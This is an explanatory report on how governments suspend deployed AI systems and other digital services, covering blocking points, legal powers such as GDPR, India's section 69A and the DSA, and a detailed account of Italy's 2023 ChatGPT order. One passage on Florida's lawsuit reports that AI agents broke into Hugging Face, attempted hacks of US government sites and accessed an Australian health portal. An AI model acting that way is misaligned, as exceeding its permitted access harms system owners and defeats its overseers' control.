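# Suspending a deployed AI system: what government orders against digital services show

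## What a suspension order is and where a service can be cut off

A suspension order is a binding decision by a regulator, a minister or a court that a digital service already in public use must stop, wholly or in part, for a time or until the company that runs it meets certain conditions. Governments have long used such orders against messaging apps and social networks, and since 2023 they have also used them against AI systems. An Italian order took the chatbot ChatGPT offline in Italy in March 2023. In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led the AI company Anthropic to shut off its most advanced models for all customers, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

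These orders raise the question of how quickly and completely a government can withdraw an AI system once millions of people use it. On 31 August 2026 the European Union added ChatGPT to its list of services with more than 45 million monthly users, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The users of such systems include businesses that have built the model into their own products, and some people who will look for a way round any block.

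How a government can cut off a service depends largely on which companies it can enforce orders against. The provider runs the service and can switch it off at the source. An intermediary is a company between the provider and the user, such as an app store, an internet provider or a cloud host. A government can order an intermediary to cut access even when the provider refuses to cooperate.

### Suspension, ban, recall and refusal

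A suspension allows the service to return. Italy's data protection regulator, Garante privacy, in its notice *ChatGPT*, gave OpenAI, the chatbot's developer, until 30 April 2023 to make the changes that would lift the order. A permanent ban sets no such conditions, but the label does not reliably show how long a service will be unavailable. Iraq banned the messaging app Telegram in April 2026, let it return in May after an agreement between the company and the regulators, and blocked it again in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Telegram blocked in Iraq amid national security concerns* (2026). Jordan announced a block on Telegram on 16 November, and Xinhua's *Jordan blocks Telegram app over national security concerns* (2026) mentions neither an end date nor conditions for lifting it.

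Some bans cover only certain users. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security removed the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from federal civilian systems (Mehrotra, *The US has banned DeepSeek from federal agencies*, 2026), but the general public could still use it. Other bans cover a whole class of product. A Chinese rule of July 2026 forced ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to pull their AI-companion apps (Stanciuc, *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight*, 2026). Users lost those apps just as they would have under a suspension order, but under a general rule each company has to work out whether its own product is covered.

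The word "recall" comes from product safety law, where it means getting goods back from the people who have them. In the European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, it also covers taking a system out of service or disabling its use. The same article defines "withdrawal" more narrowly, as stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. For a chatbot that runs on the provider's own servers, the two have much the same effect, because the provider supplies every answer and can stop doing so. Once other people hold copies of a system, a withdrawal ends new downloads, while a recall would have to reach the copies already made. Article 93 of the Act, set out in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to withdraw it, recall it or restrict its supply.

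A complete limit on data processing amounts to a shutdown for a chatbot, which cannot answer a question without processing what the user typed. This is true even though the limit, on its face, only restrains what a company does with personal data. Italy's 2023 order took this form, and OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*).

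A refusal to allow release comes earlier than a suspension, before the public has access to the system. The nearest American example was only a request. In June 2026 two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI said it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request, and Fortune (2026) contrasted that voluntary step with the order Anthropic had been required to follow.

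When the wider release followed in July, a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026) and pointed to a 2 June executive order that bars mandatory federal licensing of AI models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) nevertheless calls the administration's framework, which was still unpublished that October, a de facto licensing system. Either way, nobody lost a service they were already using. A suspension is hard to carry out because it takes such a service away.

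In September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a court for a temporary injunction that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. Such a request becomes an order only if the court grants it. *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* (Scribner, 2026) treats a statewide shutdown as an extreme scenario and limits on who may use AI, and for what, as the usual approach.

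### From the phone to the model and back

A question typed into a chatbot's phone app can be blocked in several places. *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering* (Barnes, Cooper and colleagues, 2016), written for the Internet Architecture Board, which deals with the internet's technical design, lists eight ways to stop an ordinary web request. It groups them by where the blocking happens: at the endpoints (the user's device and the provider's server), in the networks between them, or in the directories that tell one endpoint how to find the other. A chatbot can also be cut off in other ways, because its users usually need an app and an account, and its model needs a great deal of computing power.

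If Apple or Google removes the app from its app store, nobody can install it from there any more, but copies already on phones can keep working and the chatbot's website stays open. A government could instead require blocking software on phones. *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques*, by Hall, Aaron and colleagues, describes that approach as hard to scale and easy to get around.

When the user presses "send", the phone needs the numerical (IP) address of the provider's server. It gets this from the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, usually by asking a computer called a resolver that the user's internet provider runs. Under DNS blocking, the resolver withholds the address or returns a false one. The server keeps running, and i2Coalition's *DNS at Risk* (2025) points out that people can still reach it by using the IP address directly or switching resolvers. The i2Coalition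 is an industry group with an interest in opposing duties to block, but Barnes and colleagues describe the same weakness. A government can do more if it has power over the companies that keep the master records of domain names. US authorities once seized domain names of RojaDirecta, a Spanish website, through American companies that kept those records, which cut off the names far beyond the United States.

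Once the phone has the address, it sends its request through the internet provider's network in small packets. In IP blocking, the provider discards every packet bound for a listed address. This may also cut off unrelated services that share the address, and the target can move to a new one. Encryption hides the content of the request from the provider, but the first message of an encrypted connection often shows the site's name unencrypted. Hall and colleagues found governments in several countries filtering by that name. Newer techniques encrypt the name too, but in 2020 China began blocking all connections that used one of these techniques, including innocuous connections.

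Two common tools get past these blocks. A virtual private network (VPN) carries the user's traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a server elsewhere, often abroad. The local internet provider sees only the tunnel, and the chatbot's provider sees only the VPN's address. Tor passes traffic through several volunteer-run relays, with a layer of encryption for each, so that no single relay can identify both the user and the site they are visiting.

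Once a user's question reaches the provider, the provider can block it by location or by account. Geo-blocking means refusing users who appear to be in a given country, usually based on their IP address, and a VPN with a foreign exit can defeat it. Accounts give the provider more information, such as a phone number, a payment card or an employer's contract, and let it block particular customers wherever they are. Blocking by account is only as reliable as the provider's records. An order about foreigners led to a shutdown for everyone because Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*).

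The model itself runs in a data centre that may belong to a cloud host, a company that rents out computing power. If the host stops serving the provider, every user who depends on those machines loses access, even those using a VPN, until the provider finds computing power elsewhere. Governments can cut off a service in a similar way through content delivery networks, which keep servers close to users so that pages load faster.

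The last place a service can be cut off is the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. If the provider has the only copy, switching the model off ends its use everywhere, and the provider can restore it later from storage unless the weights are deleted. An order to the provider of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, does not affect copies already made.

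A network can also discard the answer as it travels back to the phone. Requests and answers often take different paths. Barnes and colleagues note that a filter that handles only answers cannot identify which page a user asked for, because the page's address appears only in the request. This is one reason detailed filtering is difficult in a large network with many exits.

Many questions reach a model without going through the chatbot's own website. When someone uses a shop's customer-service assistant, they connect to the shop's server, which calls the model through an API. The API lets other companies' software use a model that stays on the provider's servers. The user's internet provider sees only a visit to the shop. Blocking the chatbot's website would therefore not stop this traffic, but a shutdown by the model's provider would also take down the shop's assistant. The American ban on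 DeepSeek in federal agencies extends to apps built on its models, which a block on DeepSeek's own app would not affect.

Barnes and colleagues conclude that the best way to block a service is to disable it at the server. A user cannot tunnel to a model that has stopped running. But disabling a service at the server requires the provider's cooperation, and they observe that governments sometimes turn to networks and directories because the companies running the servers have not acted.

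### Four measures of an order

Time to effect is the time from when an order is issued until most of the users it covers lose access to the service. They may lose access well after the government announces its decision or the order takes legal force.

The share of use that ends is the part of the covered users' activity that stops altogether instead of continuing by another route:

share of use that ends = 1 − (use after the order, by any route ÷ use before the order)

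If a country's users send a chatbot ten million questions a day, and still send two million through VPNs and foreign accounts after a block, the share of use stopped is 80 per cent. Circumvention, meaning any use of a blocked service despite the block, can lower this figure over time, so the figure needs a date. Barnes and colleagues cite research on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, which found that blocking it had no lasting net effect on the number of people downloading from illegal sources. The same research reports that the effects of legal action against file sharing often fade after about six months. Some of those downloaders had moved to other sites, and the formula would not count this because it covers only use of the named service. An order can therefore score close to 100 per cent while the service's former users do the same things with a rival model.

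Legal durability is whether an order stays in force when someone challenges it in court or when the government changes its mind. A suspension that a judge strikes down counts as a failure here, but one that ends because the provider has met the conditions does not, since it has achieved its purpose.

Harm to others means losses to people and services that the order did not target. The most direct kind is overblocking, which cuts them off along with the target. In 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing false routes to its addresses. The routes leaked abroad, and YouTube lost service around the world until network operators restored it about two hours later.

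An order that does well on one measure may do badly on another. A narrowly targeted block spares bystanders, but Barnes and colleagues warn that it may be more complex to run or easier to evade than a broad one. Users cannot get around a complete shutdown by the provider, but it also cuts off every lawful user.

### The main cases

| Country | Date | Service | Type of order | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
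| Russia | April 2018 | Telegram | Block after a court ruling | Internet providers |
| India | June 2020 | TikTok and 58 other apps | Ministry's blocking order | App stores and internet providers |
| Italy | March 2023 | ChatGPT | Temporary limit on data processing | Provider |
| Brazil | August 2024 | X | Suspension by a Supreme Court judge | Internet providers, through the telecoms regulator |
| United States | January 2025 | TikTok | Statutory ban unless the owner sold | App stores and hosting companies |
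| Italy | January 2025 | DeepSeek | Limit on data processing | Provider |
| Iraq | April and November 2026 | Telegram | National block | Domestic intermediaries |
| United States | June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control directive | Provider |
| China | July 2026 | AI-companion apps | General rule | Providers |
| United States | October 2026 | DeepSeek | Ban on government use | Federal civilian agencies |
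| Jordan | November 2026 | Telegram | National block | Domestic intermediaries |

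## Choosing the legal power

A government that wants an AI system suspended within days has no time to pass a new law, so it must use a power it already has. The power it chooses determines who decides, how much evidence they need, and whether the provider can argue its case before users lose access.

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), lets national authorities stop a company from processing personal data. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, lets a court restrict access to a service as a last resort. India's IT ministry can block online material under section 69A of the Information Technology Act 2000. In many countries a public authority can also ask a court for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, which the court may grant well before it decides the case. The US order to Anthropic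 in June 2026 used export control law.

| Power | Who decides | What the authority must show | Does the provider get a hearing first? | When the order binds | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR limit on processing, Article 58(2)(f) | National data protection authority | A breach of privacy law; preliminary findings may do in an urgent case | Normally, but in an urgent case it may come afterwards | On receipt | When the authority lifts it |
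| GDPR urgent measure, Article 66 | A national authority other than the company's lead authority | Exceptional circumstances and an urgent need to protect people's data rights | It may come afterwards | Immediately | After three months at most |
| Section 69A, ordinary procedure | Secretary of India's IT ministry, advised by a committee | That blocking is "necessary or expedient" for security, public order or another listed interest | Yes, with at least 48 hours' notice | When the ministry issues it | No fixed end |
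| Section 69A, emergency procedure | The same secretary | The same, and that the case allows no delay | No | When the ministry issues it | No fixed end, but a committee must take up the case within 48 hours |
| DSA access restriction, Article 51 | National court | A continuing breach, serious harm and a crime that threatens life or safety | Yes, with at least two weeks for comments | When the court orders it | After four weeks, unless extended |
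| DSA interim measure, Article 70 | European Commission | An apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to users | Yes, though the time can be short | When the Commission notifies the provider | After a set period, which the Commission can renew |
| Temporary injunction in Florida | Judge | Likely success in the case, irreparable harm, no adequate other remedy and a benefit to the public | Yes, except in an emergency | When the judge orders it | When the case ends, or earlier if the judge lifts it |

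### Privacy law

Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR lets a data protection authority impose a temporary or permanent limit on processing, up to a complete ban, without having to prove that anyone is in danger. The Italian regulator, the Garante, used it against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach at OpenAI. The order ran to two pages and rested on preliminary findings, according to *The Italian Data Protection Authority halts ChatGPT's data processing operations* (2023), by the law firm Clifford Chance. The firm describes the Garante's approach as "stop the processing first – investigate later". OpenAI had 20 days after the order to send written arguments and 60 days to challenge it.

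The Garante could act alone because OpenAI had no base in the EU at the time. A company with its main EU office in one country answers mainly to that country's data protection authority, called its lead authority. Other national authorities normally have to work through the lead authority, which can take months or years. OpenAI has since set up its European base in Ireland, so the Italian regulator would now have to persuade its Irish counterpart or use Article 66 to repeat its 2023 order.

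Article 66 lets an authority bypass the lead authority when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights, but its measure applies only in its own country and lasts three months at most. To get a lasting result, it can ask the European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities sit, for an urgent binding decision. The board has two weeks to decide, by simple majority.

Norway, which applies the GDPR without belonging to the EU, took this route against Meta in July 2023. Its data protection authority temporarily barred the company from using people's behaviour to target adverts at them on Facebook and Instagram without their consent. The ban took effect on 4 August. On 27 October, a week before it would have lapsed, the board decided that the ban should become permanent and cover the whole European Economic Area. An urgent measure can therefore last longer than three months,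 but only if most of the other authorities agree.

### India's section 69A

Section 69A allows the Indian government to block public access to information "generated, transmitted, received, stored or hosted in any computer resource". It may do so only if it considers blocking necessary or expedient to protect India's sovereignty and integrity, its defence, the security of the state, friendly relations with other countries or public order, or to prevent incitement to certain serious crimes connected with these. It must record its reasons in writing. It can address the order to its own agencies or to an intermediary, whose staff risk up to seven years in prison if they do not comply.

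Rules from 2009 set out the procedure. A government body sends a request to a designated official, who must make reasonable efforts to find whoever hosts the material and give them at least 48 hours to prepare a reply. A committee of officials from several ministries and the national computer emergency team then examines the request. The secretary of the IT ministry, its most senior civil servant, makes the final decision. The whole process must be completed within seven working days.

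In an emergency, the designated official takes the request straight to the secretary, who can issue an interim order without hearing anyone. The committee must receive the case within 48 hours, and the secretary then confirms or revokes the order. There is no minimum time between the request and the block, so carrying a service can in principle become unlawful on the same day an agency first complains about it.

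No judge takes part in either procedure. A separate review committee, also made up of officials, must meet at least once every two months and can lift a block. The rules require officials to keep requests and the action taken on them strictly confidential, which makes it hard for users, and sometimes for the provider, to learn what evidence the ministry had.

### The Digital Services Act

The DSA's power to restrict access is far harder to use. The national regulator must have used up its other powers, such as fines and orders to end the breach. If the breach continues and causes serious harm, the regulator can require the company's management to draw up a plan to end it. The regulator can ask a court to restrict access only if the plan falls short and the breach also involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. Before asking, it must give the provider and other interested parties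 at least two weeks to comment. The restriction lasts four weeks. The court may allow extensions of the same length, up to a maximum number it sets, after weighing how many people would lose access to lawful information and whether they have good alternatives.

The regulator would need a breach of the DSA and an actual offence connected with it, and it would need to have tried every other measure first. A laboratory test showing that a model could help someone attack a power grid would not meet these conditions.

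The EU's listing of ChatGPT as a very large online service on 31 August 2026 did not restrict anyone's access. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to be listed, according to Channel NewsAsia's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). The listing brings stricter duties, which apply from four months after the company receives notice, so from about the end of December 2026. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the serious risks that ChatGPT poses to society, and pay for independent audits. The European Commission now supervises the company and can fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

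The designation makes little difference to the last-resort restriction. The Commission can now ask the Irish regulator to start that procedure, after holding its own consultation of at least 14 working days. An Irish court would still decide, and the conditions about serious harm and crime stay the same.

Article 70 offers a faster route because it lets the Commission order interim measures while it is still investigating a very large service. The Commission must find an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to users, but it does not have to show a crime or try its other powers first. In April 2024 it told TikTok that it intended to suspend the reward programme in TikTok Lite, an app that paid people in points for watching videos. TikTok voluntarily suspended the programme two days later. The programme was only one feature of one app, however, and the Commission would find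 it much harder to justify suspending all of ChatGPT as a proportionate interim measure.

### A court injunction: Florida and ChatGPT

An authority with no blocking power of its own can go to court. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in the state circuit court in Highlands County on 1 June 2026 (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). The suit accuses OpenAI of deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, failing to warn users, misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT is and creating a public nuisance (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026). The 83-page filing presents ChatGPT's history alongside violent events in which people had consulted it, including a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025 (Florida Phoenix, *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit*,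 2026).

The parties then spent part of the summer disputing which court should hear the case. In September a federal judge sent it back to Highlands County (Mealey's, 2026, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*). The judge found that the federal court had no jurisdiction over the state consumer law claims, even though they relied on a breach of federal law.

Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September, almost four months after filing the suit. He requested guardrails on new models and a bar on minors using ChatGPT. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) lists his other requests. OpenAI would have to stop collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent and stop misrepresenting the chatbot's safety and accuracy. The chatbot would have to stop prolonging conversations to hold users' attention. Uthmeier also objects to its human-like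 manner, including its use of the first person.

None of this would shut ChatGPT down for adults. Scribner expects that if OpenAI lost, it would either withdraw some services from Florida or change the product, which it could do nationwide or only for users in the state.

Much of the evidence in the motion concerns OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. The motion cites a break-in at Hugging Face (a site where developers share AI models), attempted hacks of US government websites, and an agent's access to an Australian government health portal. It also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour by models. Walker and Lotz add that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

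Florida also uses OpenAI's own words against it. The company had recently paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards, and Florida argues in its motion that OpenAI and Altman have "asked the government to tie them to the mast". This may help Florida show that the danger is real, but it may also weaken the case for urgency, because a judge has less reason to order a company to stop if it has already done so. OpenAI replied that it wanted to work with Florida and other states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

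By early December 2026 no ruling on the motion had become public. To win, Florida has to persuade the judge that it will probably succeed in the full case, which it failed to do in an earlier case against Snap, the company behind Snapchat. In August 2025 the state asked a federal court to make Snap obey a new Florida law limiting teenagers' use of social media, and Judge Mark Walker refused (Grande, 2025, *Fla. Judge Won't Require Snap To Heed Teen Social Media Law*). He had already found in a related case that the law was probably unconstitutional, so Florida could not show "a substantial likelihood of success on the merits" (quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Won't Order Snap To Comply With Florida Social Media Restrictions*). The comparison is limited because the OpenAI case is in a state court and relies largely on an older consumer law that applies to every business.

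Courts can act much faster when asked for a narrower order. On 10 April 2026, a woman in California asked for an emergency order, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her (Edelson PC, *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application*, 2026). Three days later, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer order (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). The order covered only that account, which OpenAI had already suspended.

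### Speed, proof and the harm an order names

Among the powers compared here, the faster ones generally demand less proof. The Garante needed preliminary findings, and India's secretary needs only to be satisfied that a block is necessary or expedient. The DSA's access restriction demands the most proof and cannot take effect in under two weeks. Fast powers save much of their time by postponing the provider's hearing, so the authority acts on its own reading of the facts. They might also be expected to have a second weakness, which is that they were written for some other harm and the authority has to describe its concern in terms of that harm.

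An authority that uses privacy law has to express its concerns as data protection breaches. The Garante was worried about wrong answers and about answers unsuitable for children, among other things. According to Clifford Chance, its order treated wrong answers as a failure to process personal data accurately, and cited the risk to children alongside a rule on children's data, because OpenAI did not check users' ages. This worked for a chatbot that had collected data on a vast number of people. An authority worried that a model could break into computer networks would struggle to find a privacy breach that matched that danger.

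Section 69A is a partial exception. "Security of the state" naturally covers a model that can attack computer networks, and the emergency procedure is at least as fast as the GDPR's. The section is less suited to harms such as fraud or emotional dependence on a chatbot, which an official would have to present as threats to public order. In 2020, the Indian government similarly treated complaints about TikTok sending users' data abroad as a matter of sovereignty and security.

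A slow procedure does not guarantee that the law will fit the concern better. After six months Florida still has no order, and it too has had to rely on an older law. It has to use its evidence about agents breaking into websites to support a claim that OpenAI misled or harmed people in Florida. The mismatch therefore has less to do with speed than with the age of the laws, most of which legislators wrote before anyone had to consider a dangerous general-purpose model.

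How an authority frames its order also affects how the suspension ends, because the provider can usually get it lifted by fixing the harm the order names. In April 2023 OpenAI satisfied the Garante with privacy notices, ways for people to opt out and age checks. If the real worry had been that the model could help someone build a weapon, the same steps would have put it back online still able to do that.

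## Ordering the provider to stop: ChatGPT in Italy, 2023

OpenAI took ChatGPT offline for users in Italy within about a day of the Garante's order, and the service stayed off for four weeks. Because OpenAI carried out the shutdown itself, the Garante never had to turn to internet providers or app stores.

### From the data breach to the order

On 20 March 2023 a software fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. For nine hours it also risked exposing the names, email addresses and partial card details of subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. It affected 1.2 per cent of the subscribers active in those hours, including up to 440 people in Italy, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed the case. OpenAI fixed the fault the same day.

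Three days later OpenAI reported the breach to the Irish data protection authority and assumed that the authority would tell its counterparts. OpenAI was about to set up a subsidiary in Ireland but did not yet have one. The Garante learned of the breach from the press and opened an inquiry.

On 30 March the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed an urgent order on his own authority. The other members of its governing panel ratified it on 8 April. The order raised four concerns, none of which was the breach itself:

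- OpenAI had not properly told users, or other people whose data it had collected, what it did with that data.
- It had no legal basis for using personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms set a minimum age of 13.

A fault that OpenAI had already fixed led to an order about how ChatGPT normally worked. The Garante announced the order on 31 March, and the Italian news agency AGI reported in *Raccolta illecita di dati* (2023) that ChatGPT had to stop until it complied with privacy law.

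### A limit on data, not a command to block

The order temporarily limited OpenAI's processing of personal data belonging to people in Italy, but did not require it to block anyone. OpenAI complied by geo-blocking the country on 31 March. The European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law, describes the block as a result of the limit.

The block did not exactly match the order's wording. The order covered everyone in Italy, including people who had never used ChatGPT but whose data was in its training material. During the ban, someone in France could still ask ChatGPT about a person in Milan and get an answer drawn from training data about that person. Read literally, the order might have required OpenAI to prevent this, which would have meant changing the service outside Italy.

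The Garante does not seem to have read it that way. In its notice of 12 April, it described the order as a limit on the data of Italian users, and its later decision does not criticise the geo-block as too narrow. The order stopped OpenAI from serving people who appeared to be in Italy, though some could still reach the service through a VPN.

### The conditions for coming back

OpenAI offered to meet the Garante on 3 April. The next day the Garante sent the company questions about how ChatGPT worked, what it told users, how it kept out children under 13 and what had happened on 20 March. The panel and OpenAI's top managers spoke by video on 5 April. In letters on 6 and 7 April, OpenAI offered to cooperate and asked the Garante to lift the limit.

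Garante Privacy replied on 11 April with a second order, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), which set nine conditions. OpenAI had until 30 April to meet the first seven, which covered the four concerns in the first order. The regulator would suspend the limit as soon as OpenAI met those seven.

The last two conditions had separate deadlines. By 15 May OpenAI had to run an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet, after agreeing the content with the Garante. By 31 May it had to submit a plan for verifying users' ages, to take effect by 30 September. ChatGPT could therefore return before OpenAI had met all of the Garante's conditions.

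On 28 April OpenAI wrote that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy the same day.

| Concern | What OpenAI had changed by 28 April | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | It explained how it used personal data in training, and linked to the explanation from the home, log-in and sign-up pages | Whether its earlier notice had broken the law |
| Legal basis for training | It named "legitimate interest" as its basis and offered forms for opting out | Whether that basis was valid, and whether OpenAI had chosen one before launch |
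| Accuracy | People could ask it to correct or delete false information about them | How to correct a model's false statements reliably |
| Age checks | New users had to give a date of birth, and existing users had to confirm that they were old enough | Whether users were telling the truth |

Under the GDPR, "legitimate interest" lets a company use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. The Garante had ruled out OpenAI relying on a contract with users to justify its data use, but let it choose between consent and legitimate interest. The Garante reserved the right to examine that choice later.

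OpenAI said it was still researching how to correct false information. The Garante had already allowed deletion instead where correction was technically impossible.

OpenAI's compliance with the age condition is less clear. The April order called for an age gate that would keep out everyone who gave an age under 18. OpenAI's gate turned away children under 13 but admitted those aged 13 to 17 if they said a parent had agreed, and the Garante still let the service return.

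### Why OpenAI complied so quickly

Complying probably cost OpenAI less than defying the order would have. A company that ignores a limit on processing can be fined up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. ChatGPT had about 1.8 million monthly users in Italy that March, but OpenAI had been selling subscriptions for only two months, so it could leave the country for a few weeks without losing much income. A geo-block was also easy to set up.

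OpenAI also had reasons to avoid a fight with a European regulator. It was setting up its Irish subsidiary. It had started 2023 with fewer than 400 employees and was already answering questions from several data protection authorities.

The terms for restoring ChatGPT in Italy were mild, and OpenAI had helped to shape them. At a hearing in April 2024, the company said its early talks with the Garante had produced a letter of commitments, which the order of 11 April 2023 followed. None of the nine conditions required OpenAI to retrain its models or remove what they had learned from Italians' data. If the Garante had demanded either, OpenAI would have had a much stronger reason to go to court or stay out of Italy. The speed of this case is therefore weak evidence of how a provider would respond to an order that threatened its main product.

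### The conditions left for later

OpenAI met one of the two later conditions much better than the other. For the information campaign, it bought space in the national newspapers *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, created a web page for users, and pointed to a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati. It had not agreed any of this with the Garante, which objected strongly three days after the deadline. OpenAI then offered to arrange messages on national radio and television. In June the Garante replied that the newspaper and television plans fell below its expectations and that it did not have enough information to judge the social media plans.

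In May OpenAI sent the Garante a list of possible age verification methods, including Italy's public digital identity system and credit card checks, and the Garante told it to choose. At the end of September OpenAI announced that it had hired Yoti, an age-checking company. After a short trial, OpenAI settled on letting users take a selfie from which software estimated their age, scan an identity document, or use a credit card in their own name. OpenAI put the average error of the selfie estimate at 1.79 years. Yoti told OpenAI only whether a user had passed, and later deleted the documents and photographs.

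Unlike the date-of-birth prompt, this verified users' ages, but it applied only in Italy and came five months after ChatGPT had returned there.

### The fine

The investigation continued for another year. The Garante sent more questions in October 2023, notified OpenAI of the alleged breaches in January 2024 and reached its decision on 2 November. On 20 December it announced a fine of €15 million, about 1.58 per cent of OpenAI's turnover in 2023.

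The largest part of the fine, €9 million, was for failings before the order of March 2023. OpenAI had not shown that it had chosen, before launch, a legal basis for training, had not told people enough about how it used their data, and had not checked ages. Its privacy policy had been available only in English and had not mentioned training on the data of people who did not use ChatGPT. The Garante gave these failings somewhat less weight because OpenAI had since improved its notices and added an age gate.

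Another €5.68 million was for the inadequate information campaign. Failing to report the data breach that had started the case cost OpenAI only €320,000, because few Italians were affected and the company had dealt with the fault quickly. The Garante also ordered a new campaign, this time lasting six months.

The Garante referred the accuracy problem, which it described as far from solved, to the Irish authority without ruling on it. It also referred the question of whether legitimate interest could justify training on personal data. OpenAI's European base had been in Ireland since 15 February 2024, and the Garante accepted that it could no longer deal with breaches that continued after that date.

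### The court's decision

OpenAI challenged the fine and the new campaign in the Court of Rome. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount, and confirmed that the challenge had automatically suspended the campaign. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision. It based its judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), on which country's authority had the power to decide.

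The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations completed before OpenAI's Irish base took effect. The failure to report the data breach, for example, was complete once the 72-hour deadline passed in March 2023. In its view, only continuing violations fell to the Irish regulator.

The judge, Damiana Colla, rejected that distinction. She relied on a 2019 European Data Protection Board opinion about companies that set up in the EU while a national authority is investigating them. Under that opinion, the case moves to the authority where the company has its base, unless the first authority has already made a final decision. The Garante had properly opened formal proceedings in January 2024, three weeks before the change, but it did not decide until November. The judge also objected that the Garante's approach would force a court to examine the breaches before it could tell which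 authority could rule on them.

She did not decide whether OpenAI had broken privacy law. The law firm ADVANT Nctm calls the result a procedural defeat that in practice amounts to a defeat on the merits (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026).

In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga find the court's reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive and warn that it opens an enforcement gap for the period when a company first launches. A company could launch in Europe without an office there, then set one up before the first national regulator finished its work. The company would not automatically escape, because its new lead authority could still pursue the case. By March 2026, however, no other European authority had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative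 AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a commentary on the ruling.

The annulment may not be final. When the ruling came out, the Garante said it needed to see the court's reasons before considering an appeal. The trade publication PPC Land reports in *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) that those reasons became available on 28 May.

The ruling did not affect the 2023 suspension, which OpenAI had not asked the court to annul. The judge noted that Article 66 of the GDPR remains available for urgent cases. A regulator in the Garante's position can therefore still act within days, but it may lose the power to fine if its investigation takes 19 months.

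### The Replika order

The Garante had used the same power two months earlier against Replika, an AI companion app. On 2 February 2023 it ordered Luka, Replika's Californian developer, to stop processing the data of users in Italy. Replika did not check users' ages and could expose children to sexual content. The Garante also worried that an app designed to influence people's moods could harm emotionally fragile people.

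The two orders were similar in form, but the Replika case moved more slowly. The Garante agreed to suspend the limit only on 22 June, more than four and a half months after imposing it, and again attached conditions. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for failings much like OpenAI's, including the lack of a legal basis, an inadequate privacy notice and missing age checks. It also found flaws in the age checks Luka had since introduced.

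The Replika case shows that a suspension under the same power does not always end as quickly as OpenAI's did. The Garante imposed an immediate limit on both companies, but the length of a suspension also depends on how soon the provider and the regulator agree on terms. Emotional attachment and sexual conversation were part of what Replika offered, whereas OpenAI could meet most of the Garante's demands by adding measures around the chatbot, without changing how it answered.

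### Real changes or better notices?

The Cross-Border Data Forum commentary argues that the 2023 order succeeded even though the fine did not. It says that within weeks OpenAI had introduced a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age verification system, "not because of a fine but because a regulator forced the issue". A more sceptical reading is that four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy produced little more than clearer notices and a field for users to enter their date of birth.

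OpenAI's account of its work before the order weakens the first reading. The company said it had offered users an online opt-out form since February 2023 and had begun documenting its legal basis in January. It had also updated its privacy policy on 14 March. Some of the improvements were therefore already under way. The commentary also overstates how quickly OpenAI introduced age checks, since the company was still relying on users' word about their age in April.

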